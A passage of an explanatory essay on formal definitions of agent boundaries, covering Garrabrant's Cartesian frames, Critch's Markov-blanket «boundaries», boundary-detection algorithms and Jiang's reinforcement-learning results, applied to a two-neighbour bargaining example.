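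Time is not a primitive either. In the introduction to his series, Garrabrant proves that, apart from trivial cases, an agent can't control anything it can observe. He takes this as a hint that what an agent can observe comes earlier in time than what it can control. The last post of the series builds an account of time on this idea, but the 2021 paper leaves time out.

The theory also doesn't identify which things are agents. Swapping the rows and columns of a frame always produces another frame, so we could treat the weather in the park as an agent that chooses between dry and wet, with Ann and Ben as its environment. In a summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*, Rohin Shah warned readers not to expect a way to look at a neural network and find the agents in it.

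This theory is about halfway to meeting the standard for a primitive. The boundary can take different values, and theorems limit what an agent can do under each. But the theorems follow from the definition of a frame, and none of them concerns what the agent should choose. The axiom that the best choice should stay the same when the boundary moves needs a rule for choosing, which the theory doesn't yet have.

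### Dividing objects or dividing possibilities

In *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022), Garrabrant later compared his approach with Critch's, starting from two ways of picking out an agent. One is to list the objects that belong to it. If the world consists of Ann, Ben and the sky, we can put Ann on one side and Ben and the sky on the other. This partitions the objects, so the numbers on each side add up to the total (3 = 1 + 2).

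The other way is to divide up the states the world can be in. Ann, Ben and the sky can each be in two states, so the world has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Ann has two possible states and her environment has four, and the numbers now multiply (2 × 4 = 8). This is a factorization of the state space. In this post, Garrabrant used "boundary" for a partition of objects and "frame" for a factorization.

Every partition of the objects gives a factorization of the states, but some factorizations don't correspond to any partition. Suppose we ignore the weather and consider only the four combinations of directions. We can identify a combination by asking which way Ann went and which way Ben went, or by asking which way Ann went and whether they went the same way. Each pair of answers fits exactly one combination, so both pairs of questions give factorizations. The second doesn't correspond to a partition, because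 "whether they went the same way" is not an object in the park.

Garrabrant's slides for a talk on factorizations list the four factorizations of a four-element set. In the park example, three of these consist of two questions each, and the fourth, the trivial one, is a single question about the whole state. A set of eight elements has 1,681 factorizations.

Garrabrant usually preferred factorizations because the world doesn't come already divided into objects. Physical things seem to come divided, so we can say which atoms belong to Canada. Drawing such a boundary is harder for a gene, a meme or an algorithm, or for an organism whose environment is predicting what it will do. He had hoped to find one true factorization underlying all the others, but came to think we may have to reason with several that have no common basis.

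### Where counterfactuals come from

Garrabrant considers the main problem of decision theory to be how to think of the world as a function of one's actions. A factorization into agent and environment solves this, because once we fix the state of the environment, each action leads to exactly one world. He concluded that the factorization "gives us all our counterfactuals", the facts about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

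Suppose that Ann and Ben both went left and met, and that it was dry. Whether they would still have met if Ann had gone right depends on how we factor the world. If the factors are Ann's direction, Ben's direction and the weather, we keep Ben's direction fixed, and they would have missed each other. If the factors are Ann's direction, whether they went the same way, and the weather, we keep fixed that they went the same way. Ben would then have gone right too, and they would still have met.

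The first answer is correct if Ben was choosing independently, and the second if he was following Ann. Garrabrant is therefore right that a factorization supplies the counterfactuals, but someone still has to pick the factorization. The natural way to pick one here is to ask whether Ann's choice influences Ben's, but that is the kind of causal fact the counterfactuals were supposed to capture.

### Thick boundaries

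So far, everything has been either inside the boundary or outside it. Garrabrant called such a boundary *thin* and said that it isn't really there, since nothing lies on it. A *thick* boundary is the overlap between the inside and the outside. He illustrated this with a region of the plane whose edge belongs both to the region and to its surroundings.

For a smaller example, suppose Ann's coat belongs both to her and to her environment. The coat is dry or soaked, Ann is warm or chilled, and the sky is dry or wet. A soaked coat requires a wet sky, and Ann can be chilled only if her coat is soaked. This leaves four possible worlds:

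| Coat | Ann | Sky |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | warm | dry |
| Dry | warm | wet |
| Soaked | warm | wet |
| Soaked | chilled | wet |

Ann's condition isn't independent of the sky, because she can't be chilled under a dry sky. But once we know the state of the coat, learning about the sky rules out nothing further about Ann. In Garrabrant's terms, the boundary screens off the inside from the outside. This is like conditional independence in probability theory, but it concerns only which combinations are possible.

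In general, let b be a state of the boundary, and let A_b and E_b be the sets of inside and outside states compatible with b. The possible worlds are all the pairs in A_b × E_b, for every b. A dry coat gives 1 × 2 pairs and a soaked coat gives 2 × 1, for a total of four. If the boundary is thin, it has only one state, and the formula reduces to the ordinary factorization, A × E.

Without physical objects, a boundary can maintain only this independence. Garrabrant described it as protecting the agent's privacy, since information about the inside doesn't get out, and the agent's free will, since the outside doesn't control the inside.

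Critch agreed with the distinctions but not with the terminology. He wanted "boundary" to cover factorizations as well, because social boundaries are often hard to describe by sorting particles. He suggested "part" and "partition" for objects, and "factor" and "factorization" for states. A boundary could then be either a part b, when physical space is partitioned into v, b and e, or a factor B, when the state space is factored into V × B × E. The interior, which he called the viscera, is v or V. Garrabrant agreed completely and said he would mostly use "boundary" for both. Critch also suggested renaming Cartesian frames "Cartesian factorizations", but Garrabrant saw little benefit in the change.

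Critch's notation treats thick boundaries slightly differently. For Ann, her coat and the sky, V × B × E has eight states. Four are impossible, including one where she is chilled in a dry coat, and something else in the model, such as probabilities, has to exclude them.

Garrabrant had written his post a month before publishing it, in response to an early draft of Critch's definition of boundaries. He later added that his approach could not express the direction of an influence. In the coat example, the four possible worlds are the same whether rain soaks the coat and chills Ann, or a chill in Ann soaks the coat and makes it rain. The final version of Critch's definition uses directed Markov blankets and distinguishes inward influences from outward ones.

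## Can a boundary be defined by the flow of information?

Garrabrant's factorizations leave out the direction of influence. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, made that direction part of the definition of a boundary. He compared his model to a Cartesian frame extended over time, with the agent divided into a boundary and an interior. He also thought boundaries could play a special role in bargaining because their meaning is relatively objective. Parties who want different things could still agree on whether a boundary is intact.

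Critch defines a living system by four properties:

- It is a part of the world.
- It has a boundary that approximately separates its interior from everything else, so that neither affects the other directly.
- The boundary divides into an active part, which carries influence outward, and a passive part, which carries influence inward.
- The boundary and the interior together make decisions that keep all four properties true.

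### Which influences can cross

Critch models the world as a Markov chain, a sequence of states W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. Each state describes the whole world in full detail. He then factors the state into four features:

W = V × A × P × E

V is the interior, A the active boundary, P the passive boundary and E the environment. In this section, P doesn't stand for probability. For one of the neighbours, V might be the brain and other organs, P the eyes, ears and skin, and A the hands and voice. E is everything else, including the other neighbour. Together, the four features must describe the world completely and count nothing twice, but they don't have to be separate regions of space.

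The definition restricts which features can affect which others from one step to the next:

| Feature now | Can directly affect at the next step | Can't directly affect |
|---|---|---|
| Interior V | V, A | P, E |
| Active boundary A | V, A, P, E | – |
| Passive boundary P | V, A, P, E | – |
| Environment E | P, E | V, A |

Light from a lamp, for example, reaches the eye at one step and the brain at a later one. The brain can't move the lamp directly, but it can move a hand that does.

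Critch asks only whether the present environment helps to predict the *next* state of the interior, for someone who already knows the present interior and boundary. The time step is essential. A simpler definition, requiring the interior and the environment to be independent at each moment given the state of the boundary at that moment, would fail for anything with a memory. If Ann looks at the sky and then closes her eyes, her memory still matches the weather, although her closed eyes no longer reveal it. Under Critch's definition, that memory doesn't count against her boundary, because it is part of her present interior.

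### Infiltration and exfiltration

No real boundary is perfect. Viruses get into people unnoticed, and brain activity creates faint electrical fields outside the head. Critch therefore measures how far a system departs from the table.

His measure is conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z). This is the amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X for someone who already knows Z. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given Z. Critch defines

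Infiltration = Agg I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

Exfiltration = Agg I(Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

Agg combines the values from all time steps into one number, for example by taking their average or maximum. Infiltration measures influence that reaches the interior or the actions without passing through perception. Exfiltration measures influence that gets out without passing through action. If both are zero, the boundary is perfect. If both are small, Critch calls the boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket".

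Suppose the interior V is a single bit and the environment E is a new fair coin toss at every step. A and P never change, so they carry no information. At each step, V copies E with probability 0.1 and otherwise keeps its value.

Someone who knows V but not E expects the interior to change with probability 0.05, because E differs from V half the time and the interior then copies it one time in ten. An event with probability 0.05 has an uncertainty of

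−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.286 bits.

If E equals V, the interior can't change, so someone who also knows E has no uncertainty. If E differs from V, the interior changes with probability 0.1, which leaves about 0.469 bits of uncertainty. The average is about 0.235 bits, so learning E removes 0.286 − 0.235 ≈ 0.05 bits. This is the infiltration per step. Exfiltration is zero because the interior has no effect on the coin.

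The choice of Agg can matter a great deal. Suppose the environment tosses its coin only once and the result never changes. The interior eventually copies the result, and then there is nothing left to copy. Over a long period, the average infiltration therefore falls towards zero, while the maximum stays at about 0.05 bits. Judged by the average, the boundary looks nearly perfect, even though the environment completely determines the interior.

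### A rule that keeps itself true

The fourth property concerns decisions. Critch defines a *decision rule* r as a function that takes the present V, A and P and gives probabilities for the next V and A. The rule leaves out E, so it can describe the system perfectly only if the environment does not directly influence the interior or the actions.

The *description error* measures how badly the rule predicts what the system does. Critch suggests using either the Kullback–Leibler divergence or the Wasserstein distance. The first is the average extra surprise, in bits, from predicting with r instead of the true probabilities. The second also takes into account how far apart the predicted and actual states are.

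In the coin example, the best rule that ignores E is "keep the present value with probability 0.95 and switch with probability 0.05". Its error is about 0.074 bits when E equals V and about 0.030 bits when they differ. The average is about 0.05 bits, the same as the infiltration. With this measure of error, the average error of the best such rule always equals the infiltration. Critch points out the special case in which zero error implies zero infiltration.

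A low error means that the rule predicts the system's decisions well, not that those decisions are good. But if a rule keeps predicting the system well over a long period, the boundary must have stayed fairly intact, and the system's own decisions can't have made the rule stop applying. The rule keeps describing the system partly because the decisions it describes keep the system going. For example, a person whose rule includes eating regularly and looking before crossing the road is likely to survive and keep following it.

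This condition is circular, but not viciously so, because a theorist can propose a division into V, A, P and E, propose a rule, and measure its error. But many systems may pass this test. A stone, for example, has a surface that shields its interior fairly well, and the rule "stay as you are" describes it for centuries. To exclude stones, the theorist has to restrict which functions count as decision rules.

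The environment has its own rule, which Critch calls the *situation rule*. It gives probabilities for the next P and E from the present A, P and E, and works perfectly only when exfiltration is zero. An organism survives only if it makes suitable decisions and its environment stays hospitable, and Critch suggests that this could define what it means for an organism to have a niche.

After his second draft, Critch found that Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Karl Friston had divided up the world in nearly the same way in a 2022 book. They also claim that organisms minimise free energy, which roughly measures how surprising their sensations are given their model of the world. Critch disagreed because many organisms settle for good enough instead of minimising anything. He also thought the claim doesn't account for organisms' ability to bargain collectively to save energy and spend it on other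 goals. Finally, he thought that organisms last because they keep functioning as decision-makers, whether or not the world surprises them.

### Does infiltration pick out violations?

*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a shorter account of the definition published in 2023, equates boundary violations with infiltration. Critch was more careful and treated some crossings as harmless. Neither applies the formulas to a negotiation, but we can try this with the two neighbours. To fix the disagreement point d, the formulas must identify what each neighbour may not do to the other when talks fail.

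Suppose the first neighbour threatens a raid. The second hears the threat, so it passes from E to P and only then to V, and there is no infiltration. A threat gets its force from the act it threatens, so the definition can allow threats as long as it classifies raids as violations. If d excludes violations, then d is (2, 2) whatever the first neighbour says.

Suppose the second neighbour's boundary is the fence, and the garden is inside it. Each evening the first neighbour tosses a fair coin to decide whether to raid. If a time step lasts a whole night, the coin determines what is left in the garden by morning, and the state of the fence the evening before does not indicate whether a raid is coming, so infiltration is 1 bit per night.

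But if a time step lasts a second, the raider is on top of the fence for several steps before reaching the garden. Someone who knows the state of the fence and the garden learns nothing more about the garden's next state from anything outside, so infiltration is zero. If we define violations as infiltration, d is (2, 2) in the first model and the agreed split is 5–5, while in the second d is (2, 0) and the split is 6–4, even though the raid is the same in both. Critch left the length of a time step for future work and didn't think it was crucial, but here it changes each side's share by one unit of food.

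A physical blow raises the same difficulty, because a fist reaches the skin before its force reaches the organs. If time steps are short, neither a blow nor a shout counts as infiltration. Longer steps don't solve the problem, because a step long enough for a blow to travel from outside the body to the interior is also long enough for a shout to reach the brain, so both count as infiltration.

Short steps do reveal one kind of force. If the first neighbour grabs the second's hand and moves it, the environment directly affects the active boundary, which is infiltration. But a stuck gate can stop a hand from moving, so ordinary resistance from the world also counts as infiltration.

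The formula can also miss violations that are too regular. Suppose the first neighbour stops tossing the coin and raids every night. Mutual information measures correlation, and an environment that never varies can't be correlated with the garden, so infiltration is zero however long the time steps are. A theorist could fix this by randomly varying the first neighbour's behaviour in the model and measuring how much the garden responds. That would measure what the neighbour could do instead of what they actually do, which is closer to what bargaining theory needs.

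Neither infiltration nor the decision rule detects coercion. A neighbour who gives up a unit of food when threatened is following their own decision rule, which includes a response to threats, so the description error doesn't rise.

Whether the measure detects a fatal blow depends on which rules the theorist allows, though Critch said that this choice wasn't important for his post. If the theorist allows any function of V, A and P, one such rule is that a body lies still once it has been hit hard enough. That rule describes a corpse very well, so the error stays low. If the theorist allows only rules that pursue the neighbour's usual goals, the corpse doesn't fit them and the error rises.

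Critch's example of a harmless crossing has a similar weakness. Two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, open their membranes to exchange DNA. Critch says Alex hasn't violated Bailey's boundary if Bailey's decision rule keeps operating and chooses to open up. But the neighbour who hands over food under threat also has a decision rule that keeps operating and chooses to hand it over. To distinguish the exchange from the extortion, we would have to compare each with what would have happened if the other party had stayed away. Gauthier's proviso requires this same baseline, and the flow of information doesn't provide it.

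A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* wrote that, for security, a guarantee that attackers can only use the known entrances "doesn't help very much". A theory of bargaining could use Critch's definition to identify the parties, but it would need a further axiom to define which crossings count as violations.

### Garrabrant's objections

Garrabrant agreed with most of the post. He had been thinking of boundaries as symmetric, so that swapping the inside and the outside made no difference, and said Critch had shown him that this was an important mistake. He still thought the boundary belongs to both the agent and the environment, as in his thick boundaries. He also objected to the physical nodes, the treatment of time, and the split between A and P.

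He first proposed splitting the boundary into an active part, the smallest that contains all the information flowing out of the interior, and a passive part, the smallest that contains all the information flowing in from the environment. These two parts could overlap. Critch replied that his own definition already tolerates some mixing, since it assigns each feature to whichever side mainly controls it, even if the other side influences it. He suggested measuring control with the Shapley value, which Hart and Moore used to divide the gains from cooperation. If blood flow accounts for 70 per cent of a hand's temperature and the surrounding air for 30 per cent, the temperature belongs to the active boundary.

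Garrabrant conceded that he had been responding to an old draft, but was still unhappy with a rule that puts every feature on exactly one side. He expected some features to seem controlled by both sides or by neither. In the hand example, a small drop in air temperature could bring the shares to 49 and 51 per cent, and the rule would then reclassify an action as a perception. Critch's method gives an answer except in a tie, but this doesn't show that the two categories are natural.

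Garrabrant also thought it was wrong to build the model from physical nodes, and wanted interiors and boundaries to be features of the world instead of sets of nodes. But he could see why Critch had used nodes, since Garrabrant's own mathematics couldn't yet handle direction. Critch had said that his four features don't need to correspond to distinct regions of space, which partly addresses Garrabrant's objection.

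Garrabrant's last objection was to modelling a system as persisting through a single line of time. He thought that time, like boundaries, is mostly about some variables screening off others. If he is right, a theory should explain the two together instead of assuming time and defining boundaries within it. Critch had acknowledged in the post that a linear sequence of states ignores relativity and quantum mechanics, but he didn't think this made his concept of a boundary useless. That seems a reasonable defence for bargaining, where the parties can agree on what time it is. Garrabrant added that by "wrong" he meant only that he wished the model were slightly different, and that he mostly didn't know how to make the changes.

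Another commenter pointed out that a baby grows inside its mother and only gradually acquires its own boundary, and that a dying person gradually loses one. This objection is harder to dismiss, because Critch's factorization divides the world in the same way at every time step and so has no obvious place for a boundary that appears or disappears.

### The grasshopper's problem

In November 2023, Abram Demski published an argument by Sam Eisenstat that Markov blankets can't follow an agent that moves. Suppose each variable in a model describes what is in one small region of space at one moment. A Markov blanket is then a set of these variables that separates the variables inside it from the rest.

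This works for a grasshopper that sits still. It also works for one that moves at a known speed in a known direction, because the modeller can tilt the blanket to follow its path. It fails if the grasshopper hops towards whichever side it senses is in the shade, because no fixed set of regions will then contain the whole grasshopper and nothing else. A moment later, the grasshopper will be in either the left-hand region or the right-hand one. If the modeller puts only the left-hand region inside the blanket, the blanket will sometimes enclose only grass while the grasshopper is outside it. If the modeller includes both regions, the blanket will always enclose some grass as well as the grasshopper.

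Observing which way the grasshopper goes doesn't help, because conditional independence depends on the model's probabilities before anyone learns the variables' values. Once we know all the values, every variable is trivially independent of every other, so any set would count as a blanket.

The modeller could instead use one variable for the grasshopper's condition, wherever it is. But Demski pointed out that a modeller who can do this already knows how to identify the grasshopper and doesn't need a blanket to find it. The modeller would have supplied the boundary along with the variables instead of deriving it.

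In a comment on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, John Wentworth replied that the argument applied only to what he called structural blankets, which are sets of nodes in a graph. He said that Markov blankets are defined more generally by statistical independence. The blanket can be any quantity that makes one group of variables independent of another, including one calculated from many regions at once. "The temperature of the grasshopper's skin" is such a quantity, even though it comes from a different region after each hop. Wentworth admitted that he didn't fully know how to handle quantities that move in this way. Critch's factorization seems to allow them, because V, A, P and E can be any features of the world's state that together describe it completely.

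Demski largely accepted the reply. He added a note saying the argument had wrongly assumed blankets must relate neatly to a causal model, and changed the title to say that agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets unless the blankets are non-causal. Wentworth agreed with Eisenstat that the simplest version of the idea leaves something out, and argued that if we already know which quantity is the blanket, we presumably know where the agent is. Demski disagreed, since we can know that skin temperature and the light on the skin form a blanket without knowing where the skin is. Demski seems right, but his example still requires someone to pick out the skin.

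His concession also undermines the distinction between actions and perceptions. To draw that distinction, Critch needs the arrows in a causal graph of small regions, which show what affects what. A blanket made from quantities that move around no longer inherits those arrows.

We can see the drawback by describing the field from the grasshopper's point of view. V is the grasshopper's inside, the boundary is its surface, and E gives the position of everything else relative to it. This factorization follows the grasshopper perfectly. But when the grasshopper hops left, every blade of grass moves right relative to it, so a movement of its legs appears to affect the far side of the field at once. The factorization gives the correct probabilities but misrepresents physical causation.

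One commenter suggested recovering the causal story by building a simpler causal model of grasshoppers and shade on top of the detailed model of regions, and requiring the two to agree about the effects of interventions. Shading the left side of the field in the detailed model would then have to produce the same hop as changing "shade on the left" in the simpler one. This idea is promising, but it again requires a suitable set of high-level variables and doesn't provide a way to find them.

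### Labels that move

*Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*, a 2022 peer commentary, objects to stable blankets on the grounds that organisms continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) presents an algorithm for finding boundaries that move or exchange matter with their surroundings. At every moment, the algorithm labels each element as part of the environment, the boundary or the interior. The labels can change over time, so the boundary doesn't have to be a fixed set of elements, but an element can only move between the environment and the interior by passing through the boundary.

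The algorithm also summarises the three groups with a few large-scale variables. If E, B and V stand for the summaries of the environment, boundary and interior, the model is

next (E, B, V) = M × (E, B, V) + constant + noise,

where M is a table of numbers to be estimated. The entries through which E would affect V, or V would affect E, are fixed at zero. Each element's measurements depend only on the summary for its current label.

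This isn't enough to identify an object, because every element has a blanket at every moment. Five balls can be labelled in 3⁵ = 243 ways at a single moment, and the number multiplies with each further moment. Beck and Ramstead therefore add a principle of parsimony and look for the labels that make the whole system's behaviour simplest to describe. They run the algorithm at least ten times and keep the result with the highest score, which increases with fit to the data and decreases with complexity.

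They tested it on four simulations. The first was Newton's cradle, in which five balls hang in a row and a swinging ball at one end knocks out the ball at the other. An older method with fixed blankets always found one object, centred on the middle ball. The new algorithm most often labelled the moving balls as the object and the stationary ones as the environment. Balls then belonged to the boundary only while they were briefly moving fast during a collision, so the boundary was empty most of the time. In the second most common result, the stationary balls were the boundary, the moving ball on one side was the object, and the moving ball on the other side was the environment.

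The second simulation was a flame burning along a fuse, which critics had used as a counterexample to Markov blankets because its matter changes constantly. The algorithm learned from 200 flames, measured at 200 places and 800 moments. It labelled the flame as the object, with boundaries at the front and back of the burning region, and followed it along the fuse. When one flame went out, the object disappeared. This at least partly addresses the worry about boundaries that come and go. On some runs the algorithm instead labelled the burned part of the fuse as the object, but that labelling scored lower.

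The third was the Lorenz attractor, in which a single point moves chaotically between two loops. The algorithm labelled the point "object" while it was in one loop, "environment" while it was in the other, and "boundary" while it passed between them. These labels may usefully summarise how the point moves, but nothing in the system resembles an agent and its surroundings.

The last was a swarm of particles that organises itself into something like a cell. Beck and Ramstead allowed for eleven objects, and the algorithm found five: the initial disorder, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. It therefore gave a membrane a new identity when its behaviour changed. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane also kept switching from one object to another. A bargaining theorist would want a party to keep its identity when its behaviour changes, because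 an agreement has to bind the same party later.

These results show that a derived boundary can move, but they don't fully answer Eisenstat. In the general form of the model, the chance that an element changes its label depends on the state of the boundary, as it should if a grasshopper's senses determine where it goes. The version that Beck and Ramstead tested drops this dependence to keep the calculations manageable. It can track a grasshopper once its hop has been observed, but it doesn't represent the hop as a response to the shade. They say that this version divides systems sensibly but is unreliable for prediction, partly because it drops the dependence and partly because it assumes linear dynamics. The algorithm also doesn't use the split between A and P, and M treats the interior and the environment symmetrically, so the algorithm finds objects but doesn't determine which of them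 act.

*Beyond Stationarity in Time Series* (2026) uses a related method, based on Markov blankets, to find periods in which different causal relations hold among a set of variables, such as measurements from a computer system. The method worked on simulated and real data with two or three such periods and linear relations. But it too has trouble with change, because information about the blanket is lost at the moments when one period gives way to another, which makes those moments hard to assign. The variables aren't agents, but if the difficulty carries over, a boundary would be hardest to locate while it is changing.

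### Boundaries chosen to meet a requirement

Sometimes the data fit several boundaries equally well, as with Newton's cradle. Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, extends Beck and Ramstead's algorithm so that a designer's requirements can help to choose between them. The subject is product design, and the boundary is the surface of an object such as a cup. The algorithm balances how well a boundary fits the data against a penalty for each requirement it fails to meet. If a feature has the value φ, the target is τ, and the designer will tolerate a difference of ε, the penalty is

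w × max(0, |φ − τ| − ε),

where w is the requirement's importance. With a target of 10, a tolerance of 1 and an importance of 2, a value of 10.5 has no penalty and a value of 13 has a penalty of 4.

In Possati's simulations, a gradual change in the requirements could make the preferred boundary jump from one type to another. When the data were weak, the requirements mostly determined the result. In the limit where the data contain no information, the requirements determine it entirely. Possati presents this as a proof of concept.

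A bargaining theorist could use the same method and require, for example, that the boundary keep the disagreement point constant during talks. But the neighbours would then have to agree on that requirement. If the first neighbour wants the well on their side, a penalty for leaving it out would produce that boundary. Critch wanted a definition that parties could accept without first agreeing on what they want, and this method loses that advantage whenever the data are ambiguous.

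### When two agents interact

Zarncke (2025), in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, looks for agents in unlabelled data, whereas Beck and Ramstead look for objects of any kind. Zarncke's method groups variables that share a lot of information and tests whether each group has an approximate Markov blanket, allowing a small leak of up to ε bits. If the test fails, the method repeats the process with fewer groups. Once the test succeeds, it sorts each group's variables into perceptions, actions and interior.

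Zarncke tested this on simple simulated agents in a shared environment. The method needed many samples, and it tended to misclassify variables that rarely changed. It also merged agents that behaved identically, such as solar panels in different places that respond to the sun in the same way. Zarncke found this counterintuitive at first but came to think it made sense, since nothing in the data distinguishes the panels.

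This result is awkward for bargaining. Two neighbours with identical gardens and habits may behave exactly alike for years and still have opposite interests in how to divide a harvest. Their conflict would appear in the data only when they started to treat each other differently.

The method also quickly merged agents that shared resources or interacted in other ways. Zarncke attributes this to the strictness of the test, because interacting agents aren't causally independent. A larger ε might keep them separate, but would also let more of the environment's influence count as harmless leakage. Critch's definition is more permissive, since it allows any amount of interaction that passes through perception and action. An algorithm using it would still have to find the right A and P in the data, and there would be many candidates for two neighbours who talk, trade and share a well.

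Zarncke says that the method can't yet find agents in real-world data. He also notes that experiments could reveal causal structure that observation alone can't, as in *Discovering Agents*, which tests how a system responds when someone changes its circumstances. This would help restore the link to causation that moving blankets lose. For now, a bargaining theorist would have difficulty deriving the parties from data, because the algorithm is most likely to report only one agent when two have something to bargain over, which is exactly when the theory needs them to be separate.

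## Is there one right place to draw the boundary?

An algorithm that reports two neighbours as a single agent is wrong only if there is a fact about where each neighbour ends. Critch thought there was, and wrote that a boundary "carves reality at the joints". Critch (2023) later described boundaries as the approximate causal separation of regions in a physical or abstract space. Abel and colleagues argue instead that where an agent ends depends on an arbitrary choice by whoever describes it.

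The two positions are closer than they look. Critch denied that a boundary is *entirely* up to the living system it surrounds, whereas Abel and colleagues are writing about the observer. Even if a system can't fully determine its own boundary, an observer may still have to decide what counts as part of the system. Critch's gloss also leaves the observer a choice, because someone has to pick the space before looking for separations in it. The important question for a theory of choice or bargaining is how much changes when the observer chooses differently.

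### One program with two boundaries

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) studies cases in reinforcement learning where it makes no difference to the agent's behaviour where the observer draws the boundary. For example, a program that plays a video game receives a picture of the screen, shrinks it to a lower resolution and passes it to a neural network, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. The program presses the same buttons whether the observer counts the shrinking as part of the program or as part of the environment.

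The theory behind such programs relies on the *optimal value function* Q*(s, a), the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. Later rewards usually count for less. The state s is a sharp picture if the shrinking is part of the program, and a blurred one if it is part of the environment. Two sharp pictures with different expected rewards may shrink to the same blurred picture, which has only one value for each action. Each boundary therefore has its own Q*, and the common assumption that the network can represent Q* may be true for one boundary but not another.

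In Jiang's smallest example, a learner has only one action. Half the time it is in situation A, where the reward is 1, and half the time in situation B, where the reward is 0. It can't tell them apart, and its only candidate for Q* predicts 0.5 in both. If the environment merges A and B, the learner faces a single situation with a random reward, and the candidate is exactly right. If the learner itself merges them, the true values are 1 and 0, and the candidate is always wrong by 0.5.

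A standard result guarantees the learner an expected reward of at least

v* − 2√(C(ε + ε_approx)).

Here v* is the best possible expected reward, and ε is the error from limited data, which we can set to zero. C is 1 when there is only one action and larger when the data rarely include some actions. ε_approx is the average squared error of the best candidate.

| Where the blurring happens | True values | ε_approx | Guaranteed reward |
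|---|---|---|---|
| In the environment | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| In the learner | 1 and 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5 |

The learner actually expects 0.5 in both cases. Since no reward is below zero, the second guarantee is worthless.

The best strategy can change with the boundary too. In a simplified version of another of Jiang's examples, a player picks one of two coins, someone tosses it, and the player wins 1 by calling the result correctly. The first coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the second 50 per cent. A blindfolded player should pick the first coin and call heads. But if the modeller counts the blindfold as part of the player, the environment displays the result before the call, and the textbook solution is to pick either coin and call whatever it shows. As with the injured arm, the modeller has put a faulty part inside the agent and then assumed that it works.

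This can matter in practice. Programmers have trained networks to imitate a planner that explores a game by restoring saved copies of the computer's memory. The saved memory can include the random-number generator. The planner then in effect knows how every future random event will turn out, while the network sees only the screen. Jiang shows that in extreme cases such a planner's choices are useless as examples, just as the choices of a player who can see the coins don't help a blindfolded player decide which to pick.

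The expected reward of a fixed strategy, measured from the start of the game, does not depend on the boundary. "Pick the first coin and call heads" wins 90 per cent of the time whichever side of the boundary the blindfold is on, and anyone can check this by playing many rounds.

The assumption that one of the candidates is Q*, by contrast, can be impossible to check from data. Jiang's proof compares two worlds with a vast number of situations. In the first, a fair coin flip sets the reward to 0 or 1 on each visit to a situation. In the second, a fair coin flip set each situation's reward permanently in advance. A candidate that always predicts 0.5 is exactly right in the first world and wrong by 0.5 everywhere in the second. As long as no situation comes up twice, the learner sees the same kind of random sequence in both worlds, so it can only guess which world it is in. A learner that could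 return to the same situation several times would soon be able to tell.

### Guarantees that hold for every boundary

Jiang's remedy is to state the assumptions and the conclusion without mentioning individual states. They can refer only to averages of the candidates' predictions, over data that the learner could naturally generate. These averages are the same wherever the modeller puts the blurring. In the one-step case, a candidate f* has to meet two conditions:

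- For every strategy that follows from one of the candidates, the average prediction of f* equals the average reward.
- The average squared error of any other candidate exceeds that of f* by exactly the average squared difference between their predictions.

The second condition is there because the learner picks the candidate with the smallest squared error. Suppose the reward is 0.5 in both A and B. A candidate that predicts 1 in A and 0 in B is right on average, but its squared error is 0.25. The learner would instead pick a candidate that predicts 0.6 in both, which is wrong on average but has a squared error of 0.01.

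In the original example, the candidate that always predicts 0.5 meets both conditions under either boundary. Jiang's theorem then guarantees an expected reward of at least v(f*) − 2√(Cε), where v(f*) is what the learner would get by acting on f*. With unlimited data, this lower bound is 0.5 wherever the blurring happens. If the standard assumption holds under at least one boundary, Jiang's assumption holds under all of them. Jiang also extends the method to problems with many steps.

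A drawback of the new guarantee is that it compares the learner with what its own candidates could achieve rather than with the best possible agent, because which agent is best depends on the boundary. Jiang also admits that the test for whether an analysis is invariant is not perfectly rigorous, and doesn't ask researchers to give up boundary-dependent analyses, which are mathematically easier.

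### Redrawing a line and moving a fence

If every result worth having is invariant to where the boundary is drawn, a theory does not need the boundary B as a primitive. Nash's bargaining solution handles the arbitrary zero of utility this way. It uses only gains over the disagreement point, so the zero cancels out. A bargaining theorist might hope that the boundary would cancel out too.

Where a modeller draws the boundary should not affect the result when only the description changes. If talks fail, the second neighbour eats 2 units from their garden, whether the modeller counts the garden as part of the neighbour or as something the neighbour uses. The harvest should be split 5–5 in both models. But if the neighbours move the fence so that the well is on the first neighbour's side, the first neighbour's garden produces 3 units, the second's produces 1, and the split becomes 6–4. A theory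 that was invariant to changes like this would have to ignore who has the well. It would also have to ignore who owns Hart and Moore's yacht, which determines whether the chef's training is worthwhile.

The staircase suggested an axiom that the best choice should be the same for either value of B. This now seems to hold when changing B only redescribes the situation, but not when the situation itself changes. The two treatments of the cracked stick gave different advice because the modeller assumed in the second that the person knew about the crack, and redrawing the boundary would not by itself give the person that knowledge.

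For a person choosing alone, a theorist could prove that the results are invariant under redescription of the boundary B, and then drop B. In bargaining, boundaries actually move, so the theorist needs B to specify which changes should matter. Invariance under redescription then becomes one of the axioms that constrain B.

### Four conditions for agency

Jiang assumes the programs are agents. Abel and colleagues argue that whether something is an agent depends on a *reference frame*, a broader idea than a Cartesian frame. They divide an account of agency by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues into four conditions, and argue that for each condition, an observer has to settle something before judging whether it is met.

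| A system is an agent only if it | The observer first has to settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| has a boundary | where the system ends | a learning program, with or without its random-number generator |
| is the source of its actions | which causes to consider | a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it |
| has a goal | which goals are meaningful | a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees |
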